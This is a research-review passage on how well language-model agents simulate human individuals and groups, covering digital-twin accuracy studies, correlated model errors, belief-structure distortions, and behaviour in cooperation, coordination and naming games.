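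Preference training may also change agents' average behaviour. In Smallville, Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it had nothing to do with her interests, and Park and colleagues suspected that training to follow instructions had made the agents too cooperative. Taillandier and colleagues worry that safety training filters out aggression and conflict, which would be a serious problem for simulations of polarisation or a riot.

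### Shared models and shared errors

In most simulations, one language model makes the choices for every agent, so a mistake in the model affects all of them. Suppose the model has sick agents stay home 20 percentage points more often than real people do. In a survey of 1,000 agents, the standard error for a yes-or-no question would be less than two points, but the result would be about 20 points too high, and adding a million agents would not correct this bias.

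Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly errors are shared among agents that bet on the answers to factual questions. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4. An unlimited number would also be worth about 1.4, because the formula approaches 1/ρ. Preference training was a large part of the cause. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one.

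Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, and mixing models from two developers brought it down to 0.40. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

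These studies used questions with correct answers, but simulated people don't need to be right. Real people share misconceptions, so a realistic simulated population should have some correlated errors. However, the errors that agents share come from the language model, and there is no reason to expect them to match those of the population being simulated.

Researchers disagree more about how similar models are when there is no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models on open-ended requests. The 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study measured similarity against replies to unrelated requests, a baseline that makes any two replies to the same request look similar. Some excess similarity remained after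 they corrected for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied replies, which suggests that better personas might add variety.

### What this design can express

Despite these problems, a language-model agent can do things that a fixed rule can't. Dana's reply in the example was neither of the two named options. In Smallville, a user could declare that Isabella's stove was burning, and she would turn it off and remake her breakfast, although nobody had written a rule for burning stoves. When a user made her shower leak, she fetched tools to repair it. The modeller of an ordinary ABM would have to anticipate a leaking shower to get the same behaviour.

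Agents can also hold conversations and use what was said later. When John meets his son Eddy in Smallville, the program retrieves what John remembers about Eddy and prompts the model for what John would say. It then does the same for Eddy, adding the conversation so far to the prompt, and alternates between them until one ends the conversation. Both agents store the exchange. If a colleague told Dana that the virus was just a bad cold, that sentence could appear in her next prompt, but she might not respond to it as a real person would.

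The replies also contain reasons, which can suggest explanations the modeller hadn't considered. But a stated reason may not be what caused the choice. Dana's prompt asked for the letter first and the reason second, and the model produces text in order, so the words about losing hours can't have influenced the choice, though the memory in the prompt may have. If the model writes its reasons first, they become part of the input for the answer and can affect it. Oh and Gobet mention one model, trained on risky choices, whose written reasoning affected how accurately it predicted people's decisions.

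An agent's description of itself can also conflict with its behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which an agent chose "extraverted" as its personality but acted more like an introvert in conversation. Lee and Wang cite an earlier finding that agents' later choices frequently differ from their stated preferences.

A modeller can check a stated reason by changing the circumstance it refers to. In Dana's case, the modeller deletes the memory about her manager, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and runs both versions many times. If she goes to work just as often without the memory, fear of losing hours didn't cause her decision.

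## How closely do language-model agents match particular people?

Researchers test how closely an agent matches a particular person by asking both the same questions and comparing their answers. The agent, which they call a digital twin, is built from that person's data. Two large American studies did this and got results that seem hard to reconcile. In one, agents reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. In the other, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20.

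### Interviews and the two-week retest

The 85% figure comes from the 2024 version of the interview study by Park and colleagues, which used GPT-4o. They have since rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5. After the interview, the 1,052 participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five short economic games for real money and took part in replications of published experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

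The repeat shows how consistent people's answers are. On the 150 GSS questions that counted towards the score, participants gave the same answer both times in 79.5% of cases. People change their minds, misread questions or have no firm view, so it would be unfair to expect an agent to match every answer. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves

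The table gives results for several kinds of agent. Errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the predictions | GSS accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | 0.39 |
| The same typical answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.29 |
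| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.21 |

Dividing accuracy by the retest score makes weak methods look strong. Giving everybody the most common answer to each question still scores 75%, with no information about any individual. Demographic personas close 5% of the gap between that baseline and the retest score, interviews close half, and interviews with survey answers close two-thirds. That is still a substantial achievement, since the model had no access to anyone's answers to the question it was predicting.

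An agent can in principle beat the retest, although researchers often treat it as a ceiling. Suppose Dana, the worker with the cough, has no settled view on a question and answers at random each time she is asked, with an 80% chance of saying yes. She agrees with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while an agent that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. However, people who remember their first answers look more consistent than they are, which makes the retest harder to beat. Participants' consistency over two weeks exceeded the published reliability estimates for 108 of 131 GSS questions, so this retest is probably a demanding benchmark.

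The interviews didn't help the agents predict participants' choices in the economic games. In the dictator game, a player divides some money with a stranger. In the trust game, a player sends money to another player, the experimenters triple it, and the recipient decides how much to return. No agent clearly did better than a prediction that everyone would make the average choice. Within each game, the correlation between agents' and participants' choices averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between participants' own first and second choices. The model could infer a good deal from the interviews about people's opinions and circumstances, but very little about who would be generous with money. The games may be the more relevant test for simulating a worker who loses pay by staying home.

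(Three of the study's authors also founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it, and the revisions came afterwards.)

### Twins in 19 new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They used the Twin-2K-500 panel, whose roughly 2,000 members had each answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had introduced the panel in *Database Report* and built twins with an accuracy of 72%, or 88% after normalising. But that study tested the twins on a fairly narrow set of well-known experiments and surveys, and did not compare them with simpler personas.

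Peng and colleagues invited panel members back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. They said, for example, how willing they were to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. The twins then answered the same questions. Each twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the person's earlier answers in the prompt. Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by distance:

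accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome:

r = covariance of twins' and people's answers / (SD of twins' answers × SD of people's answers)

where SD is the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if twins' answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and around 0 if the twins' answers don't help to tell people apart.

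| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with GPT-4.1's answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over no information, and by no statistically significant amount over demographics. They did improve the correlation, but it is still low at 0.20, which means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. If answers follow a bell curve, someone using the twins to guess which of two people scored higher would be right about 56% of the time.

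Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero. The twins weren't especially good at predicting the average human answer either. Their average differed from it by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error one would get from averaging the answers of ten people.

### How both results can be true

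Suppose 80 of 100 people say yes when asked whether they would stay home with a cough. Agents that all say yes are 80% accurate. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the agents' normalised accuracy is 80/90, or 89%. But these agents don't show which 20 people would go to work. Because the agents' answers don't vary, their correlation with people's answers is undefined. Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

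Now suppose a second set of agents says no for 20 people and is right about eight of them. These agents miss 12 people who would go to work and wrongly pick 12 who would stay home, so they are only 76% accurate. Their correlation is

r = (0.08 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25

where 0.08 is the share of people for whom both the agent and the person say no. The second set is less accurate, yet it says more about who differs from whom, and it also gets the total right.

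Studies calculate the correlation between agents' and people's answers in two ways. Peng and colleagues calculate it across different people's answers to the same question. In 2024, Park and colleagues calculated it across each person's answers to different questions. An agent can score well on this second measure partly by predicting which questions usually get high answers, which requires no information about the person it represents. In the economic games, for example, it can predict that people usually give away less in one game than in another. Agents built from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves had the highest correlation across games, 0.57, but the lowest across people, 0.02. Agents built from interviews had correlations of 0.48 across games and 0.11 across people.

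But the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies. On GSS questions with ordered answers, agents with interviews and survey answers had a correlation across people of about 0.64. This is an estimate for the underlying attitudes, which is usually higher than a correlation between the answers themselves. Even so, it is far above 0.20, so the tasks and data must matter too.

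GSS questions often resemble one another. Someone's view on one kind of public spending is a good clue to their view on another, and Park and colleagues removed only the target question from the agent's input. In an earlier check with GPT-4o and 100 participants, removing the whole block of related questions cut accuracy from 64% to 60%. Peng and colleagues asked about particular articles, jobs and advertisements, and a personality questionnaire may contain few clues to how someone would answer those questions.

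The researchers tested this explanation by training a conventional machine-learning program for each outcome. The program received the same 500 answers per person, plus the real answers that up to 650 other participants had given to the target question. Its predictions still had a correlation below 0.29 with people's answers. A larger sample might have helped, but much of the problem seems to be that the 500 answers contain little information about the new outcomes. The twins did as well on correlation as a program trained on about 180 participants. On the GSS, interview agents were about as accurate as a program trained on 200 participants' answers to each question. On these measures, then, the agents in both studies could replace a survey of roughly 200 people for predicting the other participants' answers.

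Better models match people more closely on some measures. With the original prompt and 50 of the interview participants, GSS accuracy rose by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Claude Opus 5.5. Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 did not consistently improve results on the games. Nobody seems to have rerun all 19 of Peng and colleagues' studies on models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol or Opus 5.5, so the 0.20 applies to GPT-4.1.

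Studies in other countries also find a gap between how well agents match groups and how well they match individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 agents, each built from the attributes of a European Social Survey respondent in one of 28 countries. On 15 attitude questions, the correlation between the agents' answers and those of their matched respondents was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The agents' answers were closer than real people's answers to the typical answer for someone with the same profile.

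In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave agents more information, using Dutch panel members' background and survey answers from before 2023 to predict the same people's later answers. This brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one, especially for stable attributes and values, but the agents remained limited in predicting individuals' answers.

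*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives a similar warning about personality questionnaires. Models often had a low average error because they stayed close to typical scores, so a low average error is weak evidence that they would do well for people with unusually high or low scores. The evidence of a match to individuals was most convincing for GPT-4, but only in some cases.

### Five distortions

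Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five.

The twins, which are language models given personas based on real people, showed a problem called insufficient individuation. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from the answer GPT-4.1 gave without a persona, and 25.2% away from the real person's answer. The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

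Stereotyping means relying too much on demographics. Twins given the full 500 answers differed from twins given just 14 demographic facts by an average of only 13.2% of the response scale. In one exception, a study that asked people how much they felt a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, although accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two demographically similar people who answer 2 and 4. If their demographic twins both answer 3 and their full twins answer 3 and 5, every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins get the order right.

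Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than others. In these studies, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The lower accuracy for poorer people may reflect less consistent answers rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. In the interview study, agents did worst for people who hadn't finished high school and for the poorest households, and those groups' own answers also changed most over two weeks. Political moderates were among the hardest to predict in that study, perhaps because Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, whereas a measure based on distance favours people whose answers lie near the middle of the scale.

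Peng and colleagues also found ideological biases. Compared with their human counterparts, twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. They were also more likely to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare.

Hyper-rationality means that twins show more knowledge or better reasoning than the people they represent. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when real participants didn't. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. The default effect is people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. Twins didn't show it in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a classic design, probably because of contamination, meaning that GPT-4.1's training data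 included the classic result. Successful replications of famous experiments are therefore weak evidence that an agent will respond realistically in a new situation.

Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions in their agents. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time, with an agent given a demographic persona 69% of the time, and with an agent given no persona 64% of the time. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies, by contrast, were closer to both of those other kinds of agent than to the person. The interview agents showed almost no partisan lean, but they still had trouble with the games.

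"Hyper-rational" doesn't describe the agents' errors there very well, though. In the trust game, participants sent 68% of their money on average, while the agents sent 52%. Recipients returned 47% of the tripled amount, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41, and a player who wanted to maximise earnings should have sent everything. In a public goods game, where contributing costs the contributor money, participants contributed 74% and the agents 56%. Without any persona, the model gave half its money in both games. Park and colleagues attribute the agents' choices to this default, which the interviews barely changed.

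The agents also exaggerated how people respond to circumstances. In one experiment, participants judged harm differently depending on whether it seemed intentional. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations among participants, 0.81 among agents with interviews and survey answers, and 2.52 among agents with demographic personas. Across five experiments, the typical effect was 4.9 times too large with the fuller personas and 8.2 times too large with the demographic ones. With the fuller personas, the effects mostly ranked correctly from smallest to largest, so the agents might help a researcher choose which experiment to run, but not decide how many people to recruit. In four of the experiments, a researcher relying on the interview agents would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition when 21 to 145 were needed.

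### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

Agents can match people's answers to individual questions but still get the relationships between answers wrong. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic Personas Distort the Structure of Human Belief Systems*, found that beliefs were more tightly linked among personas in 28 language models than among the US public. Real people often combine views that don't seem to belong together, such as conservative views on taxes and liberal views on abortion, or distrust of both the government and business.

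In the interview study, richer personas partly corrected this. A single underlying dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in participants' GSS answers, compared with 43% for agents with demographic personas and 24% for agents given interviews and survey answers. Ideology was also more strongly correlated with other attitudes among agents than among participants. The average correlation was 0.57 with demographic personas and 0.38 with the fuller ones, compared with 0.26 among participants.

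Part of this exaggeration would happen with any good predictor, because predictions leave out much of the random noise in people's answers. A conventional machine-learning program made the links between questions 1.45 times as strong as they were among participants. Agents with the fuller personas made them 1.74 times as strong, and agents with demographic personas made them 2.83 times as strong. So the language model adds some exaggeration, but with the fuller personas it adds less than a direct comparison with participants suggests.

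The error could matter in an epidemic simulation. If fear of the virus, trust in the government and willingness to wear a mask are too strongly correlated, the simulated population will contain too many people who take every precaution and too many who take none. People who take none are likely to catch the virus and pass it on, so the simulated outbreak may follow a different course even if the share of people taking each precaution is correct.

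### Models trained on human choices

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained it on some participants' interviews, survey answers and choices, then tested it on the others. GSS accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, which is higher than Claude Opus 5.5 reached without such training. When they trained the same model with only demographic information, it scored 62.2%, so training worked well only when combined with detailed information about the person.

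Training also removed most of the model's exaggeration of effects in the experiments. The typical predicted effect was now the right size, although the model predicted no effect in one experiment where participants had shown a clear one. But the model had trained on other participants' responses to the same experiments, so a researcher would need to run a study before using this method to predict its results. In the games, the trained model reduced its average error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

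Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, covers a much wider range of tasks. Its developers reported in 2025 that it predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did, and that it also worked when they changed an experiment's story or structure, or used a kind of task absent from its training. However, Centaur usually predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices in the same session. Dana's choice on Wednesday isn't hard to guess if one knows that she stayed home on Monday and Tuesday, but a digital twin has to predict it from her answers to different questions.

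Oh and Gobet's tests suggest that such models do more than continue a pattern of earlier choices. But when Peng and colleagues built digital twins with Centaur instead of GPT, the results were worse. They suggest that the cause may have been the older Llama model underneath Centaur or the format of their questions, so this doesn't show that training on human choices is a bad idea.

### New people and new questions

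Whether a test result applies to a simulation depends on what was new to the model in the test. A model that has trained on other people's answers to a question can predict a new person's answer much more easily than it can predict anyone's answer to a question nobody has asked before.

| Test | People | Questions or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, prompted agents | New to the model | Established survey, games and experiments |
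| Park and colleagues, trained model | New | The same as in training |
| Toubia and colleagues | New to the model | Mostly well-known experiments and surveys |
| Peng and colleagues | New to the model | Some new, some from published research |
| Jia and colleagues | Same as in the survey histories | Later survey answers |
| Centaur, main test | New | The same experiments as in training |
| Centaur, further tests | New | Changed or unfamiliar tasks |

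In the prompted tests, the model's prompt included some of the person's other answers, but the model had not been trained on data from the group. Even an established question can be a fair test of whether an agent matches a particular person, because published results show only what people usually say, not this participant's answer. It is a poorer test of whether the agent predicts the aggregate outcome or how people respond to circumstances, since both may be described in the model's training data.

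*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) sets a stricter test with the Twin-2K-500 panel. It uses some respondents and products to work out which survey answers matter for a prediction, then tests the system, unchanged, on different respondents and products. It also scores the predictions separately against people's answers in two survey waves. An epidemic modeller would need an equivalent test for decisions instead of products. For example, the test could compare predictions with whether people outside the training data went to work during an outbreak that began after the model's training ended.

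## Do groups of language-model agents behave like groups of people?

When agents interact, each agent's choice affects the next one's situation, so errors about individuals can cancel out or build up. Differences between members matter too. In Granovetter's crowd, how much people's thresholds varied determined whether a riot grew. To test a simulated group properly, researchers need a game that groups of real people have played under the same rules.

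### A Prisoner's Dilemma with hundreds of players

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran such an experiment with people. They placed players on two networks, a lattice of 625 positions with four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 positions with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round a player either cooperated or defected, and the choice applied to all of that player's neighbours at once. The player then earned the following from each neighbour:

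| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 7 | 0 |
| Player defects | 10 | 0 |

A player with three cooperating neighbours and one defector earns 21 by cooperating and 30 by defecting, and defecting never earns less than cooperating. But each player on the lattice earns 28 if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects. In the human experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, at similar rates on both networks.

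Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had nine open-weight models (ones anyone can download) play the same game on the same networks. Each round, the prompt listed what the agent and its neighbours had chosen and earned, and the agent replied GREEN or BROWN. The colours stood for cooperating and defecting, and made the models less likely to recognise a famous game. The prompt also stated that the neighbours were human, which substantially affected what the agents did.

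The nine models cooperated at very different rates. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used a version of Meta's Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its cooperation on the lattice was closest to the human data. Because they chose the model this way, its match to the lattice total is only weak evidence that the agents resemble people. It is more encouraging that the model's cooperation on the uneven network also fell early and then levelled off, as it did in the human data, and that the two networks again gave similar results.

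Individual agents matched people less closely. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, and the standard deviation of that share across players. In the reshuffled versions, players got new neighbours every round.

| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Spread, people | Spread, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
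| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

A spread of 0.069 is very small. If every agent had a 29% chance of cooperating in each of 50 rounds, luck alone would produce a spread of 0.064. So in a game of about that length, the lattice agents would have differed from one another only slightly more than identical agents choosing at random.

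The results look much better on the uneven network, but I suspect the network itself is the reason. Its agents have different numbers of neighbours and keep the same ones throughout, so their circumstances differ for the whole game. Reshuffling the neighbours cut the agents' spread on both networks, while people's spread was higher in the reshuffled games. People evidently differed in ways that didn't depend on who their neighbours were. Assigning the agents a gender, describing them as high-school students or giving them random sampling temperatures made little difference.

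The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line depended on whether they had just cooperated or defected. The agents' responses were often steeper and weren't linear. On the lattice, the agents' chance of cooperating after a cooperative move typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After a defection, it moved in the opposite direction from people's as the share of cooperating neighbours rose.

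Some of the human participants may have played without a stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with players who chose at random. On the lattice, round-to-round changes in cooperation then followed the human data more closely, and the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The error in agents' responses after cooperating fell from 40 points to 26. But the typical error in total cooperation rose slightly, from 9.8 points to 10.9, and on the uneven network the distribution of individual cooperation rates matched the human one slightly less well.

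They also tried other proportions, and the total fitted best when 60% of the players chose at random. The typical error was then 4.9 points, half that of the simulation with only language-model agents. The Llama agents cooperated too rarely, so adding random players, who cooperate half the time, raised the average. The better fit doesn't show that most of the human participants chose at random, but a modeller who looked only at the total might conclude that they did.

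### Coordinating without talking

Too little spread can also change how a group solves a problem. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of agents with human groups of 2 to 17 players in a number game. Each player submits a number without seeing the others', and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games also by exactly how much.

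Human groups corrected about 77% of the error in their total on average, while groups of language-model agents corrected 139% of it and often swung back and forth around the target. A group can overshoot when too many players adjust at once. If three players' numbers add up to 30 too much and each player subtracts 30, the total ends up 60 too low, but if only one does, the group hits the target. In groups of 10 to 17 with exact feedback, 19% of human players kept the same number for a whole game, whereas no language-model agent did so under any condition.

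Some agents were nevertheless about as quick as people. In groups of two or three with exact feedback, people needed 4.3 rounds and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, needed 5.0. When players learned only the direction of the error, people needed 9.3 rounds and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 6.7. The two kinds of group still worked differently, since people got faster by 0.6 to 0.9 rounds with each game and most of the models barely improved. The other models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, so these results describe models from 2024 and 2025.

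### Matching the start but not the end

A broader test is SILICA, a set of five games with published human results. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran it 9,115 times with twelve open-weight models. All were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the largest was Qwen3-32B.

In the public goods game, each of four players receives 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pool. A contributed point therefore returns 1.6 points to the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People typically contribute about half their points in the first round and around 15% by the tenth.

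For eight of the eleven models with enough data, average contributions in the first round were within ten percentage points of the human average, but by the last round none were. Contributions rose from the first round to the last for seven of the models, stayed the same for three, and fell for only one. For example, contributions by agents running on Gemma 2 rose from 50% to 99%.

The match in the first round may also be less meaningful than it looks. Two models contributed 50% in every run, and half is an obvious default for a model that has to divide something. Human groups can average half while their members contribute very different amounts.

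A traditional decision rule matched people's behavior much better than the language models did. Bin Tareaf also ran the game with conditional cooperators, agents that base their contributions on what others contribute. Their contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate in 20 to 50% of rounds on average. Agents using a simple learning rule cooperated in 42%, while ten of the twelve language models cooperated in at least 73% and the other two in at most 7%.

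When people can pay to punish others in the public goods game, contributions rise. But the option to punish reduced final contributions in four of the nine language models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment generally had the largest falls. The human benchmark is a single experiment. A modeller who used these agents to evaluate fines for breaking quarantine could recommend the wrong policy.

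Larger Qwen3 models behaved more like people in a game where each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one point less than the other player. People most often ask for 17. The models' distribution of choices came steadily closer to the human one as model size increased from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the largest was the closest of all twelve models. But in the public goods game, the largest Qwen3 model contributed 15% in the first round and nothing in the last, so larger models weren't more like people in every game.

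### Changing the order of two options

Bin Tareaf also made small changes to the prompts. Listing the two actions in the opposite order, with the wording and payoffs unchanged, reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1. For Phi-3, showing the persona as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of groups that agreed on a common name from 90% to zero.

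Changes of this kind, which present the same information differently, had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as giving the agents a selfish persona or describing one option as risky, had an effect in 56 of 111. Much of that is desirable, since selfish people should cooperate less. But Qwen3-8B's cooperation also fell by 99 points when the prompt told it to reason step by step before answering, which is harder to justify.

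An ABM's logit rule gives the same probabilities whichever option the programmer lists first. With a language model, the order may affect the result, so a researcher has to vary it. In the earlier example, agents were more cautious with "learns" than with "knows", but those words differ in meaning. Here the result depended on the order of the options, which doesn't change their meaning and which most researchers wouldn't think to report.

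### Recall or a response to payoffs?

The games in SILICA are famous, so language-model agents could match human behaviour because the games appeared in their training data. Bin Tareaf tested for this contamination by changing the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour was no longer advantageous.

In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Human responders often reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, and so earns more points by rejecting any offer below 40 and accepting any offer above it. An offer of 37 can therefore distinguish an agent that follows the familiar human pattern, which would accept it, from one that responds to the new payoff, which would reject it.

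Bin Tareaf gave every model the same range of offers, from 10 to 50 points, because the models playing proposer rarely offered between 30 and 40, where the two explanations differ. R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, was the only one of the twelve to put its cutoff in the right place. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted 40 or more. Two others moved their cutoff in the right direction, two moved it in the wrong direction and three left it where it was. Three had no clear cutoff in the altered game, including Qwen3-8B, which accepted 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing.

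The best evidence of recall came from Qwen3-32B. In the ordinary game, it had no cutoff for accepting offers. When the payoffs changed, it began rejecting offers up to 30 and accepting 33 and 37. This is roughly how people play the ordinary game, but it loses points in the altered one. In a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating was always the better choice, the model never defected in the first nine rounds, then defected 32% of the time in the last. People often defect in the last round of the normal game because nobody can retaliate afterwards, but in this version defecting gained nothing.

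These tests had no human participants, so they can't show how closely agents match people under the altered payoffs, though most people would presumably take 40 points over 10. The result for reasoning also comes from a single small model that completed only part of the tests. R1-Distill was no closer than its neighbours to human cooperation rates, so a model that responds sensibly to incentives may not behave more like people.

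### The naming game dispute

In a naming game, players meet in random pairs and try to pick the same name. No name is better than any other, and nobody sees what the whole group is doing. Groups of people still end up agreeing on one name.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, reported that groups of language-model agents also settle on shared conventions. In the main experiment, 24 agents interacted in pairs, each choosing one of ten letters and remembering its last five encounters. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Populations of all four models tested settled on one letter, and Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations did so within about 15 rounds. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. Its stated subject was how populations of AI agents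 behave, and it did not present the agents as substitutes for people.

The populations also developed a collective bias, favouring some letters over others even when individual agents showed no detectable preference in their first choice. A small group of agents that always used a different letter could overturn an established convention once it was large enough.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have learned about such games in training. They showed the instructions to 14 models and prompted them to name the theory behind the game and predict its outcome. Most identified it as a coordination game and stated that a player should repeat a choice that has worked. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that one can't tell from the results whether the agents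 had developed a convention or reproduced what researchers had written about conventions. They also thought the convergence was fairly trivial, because the simulation's rules had agents drop the alternatives after a match.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the agents' prompt describes a game between two players. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they faced one player or a population, every answer was "one player". Sticking with the first successful letter is a good strategy against one partner, but in a population it would leave different pairs using different letters. Some Llama 3.1 populations also abandoned a convention without outside pressure, which departs from the textbook account. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a real problem. In their informal tests in 2024,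 most models said they based their choices in the ultimatum game on the existing literature.

I find the reply convincing about the population, because it is hard to see how training text could determine which arbitrary letter a group chooses or when the group gives it up. The reply is less convincing about the individual agents. In one test with two letters, agents repeated a successful first choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. They could have learned this behaviour from text about coordination games. The behaviour is also close to a rule that a modeller could write in two lines, and a classic ABM of the naming game reproduces the populations' path to agreement well.

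SILICA adds a third explanation. In its naming game, six models reached agreement as early as the software could detect it. For the five with surviving transcripts, each of the first 20 pairs matched, always on the first letter in the list. The agents didn't need to negotiate because they all saw the same list and made the same first choice.

Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent. Agents running seven of the eight models still agreed in every run, but needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many encounters. Those running the eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. With the five fastest models, agents still settled on the same letter as before, so a shared preference for that letter helped them, but they now needed some negotiation too.

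This doesn't undermine the original experiment, because Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for every agent at every encounter. They had also found that agents choosing from the whole alphabet nearly all pick A first, and so agree on A. But the main experiment left A out, and two of the four models showed no significant preference among the ten letters at the start, so their agreement did depend on interaction. SILICA's result is mixed for Barrie and Törnberg's argument. Whether a model could name a game when asked didn't predict how it played, so asking is a poor way to find out whether recall drives the behaviour.

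The evidence on either side of this question does not establish that groups of language-model agents change their conventions as groups of people do. In human experiments, a committed minority needed to be about 21 to 25% of the group to overturn a convention. Bin Tareaf could estimate this share for seven models. It was 20% for two of them and 30% or more for the other five.

### Communities of chatbots

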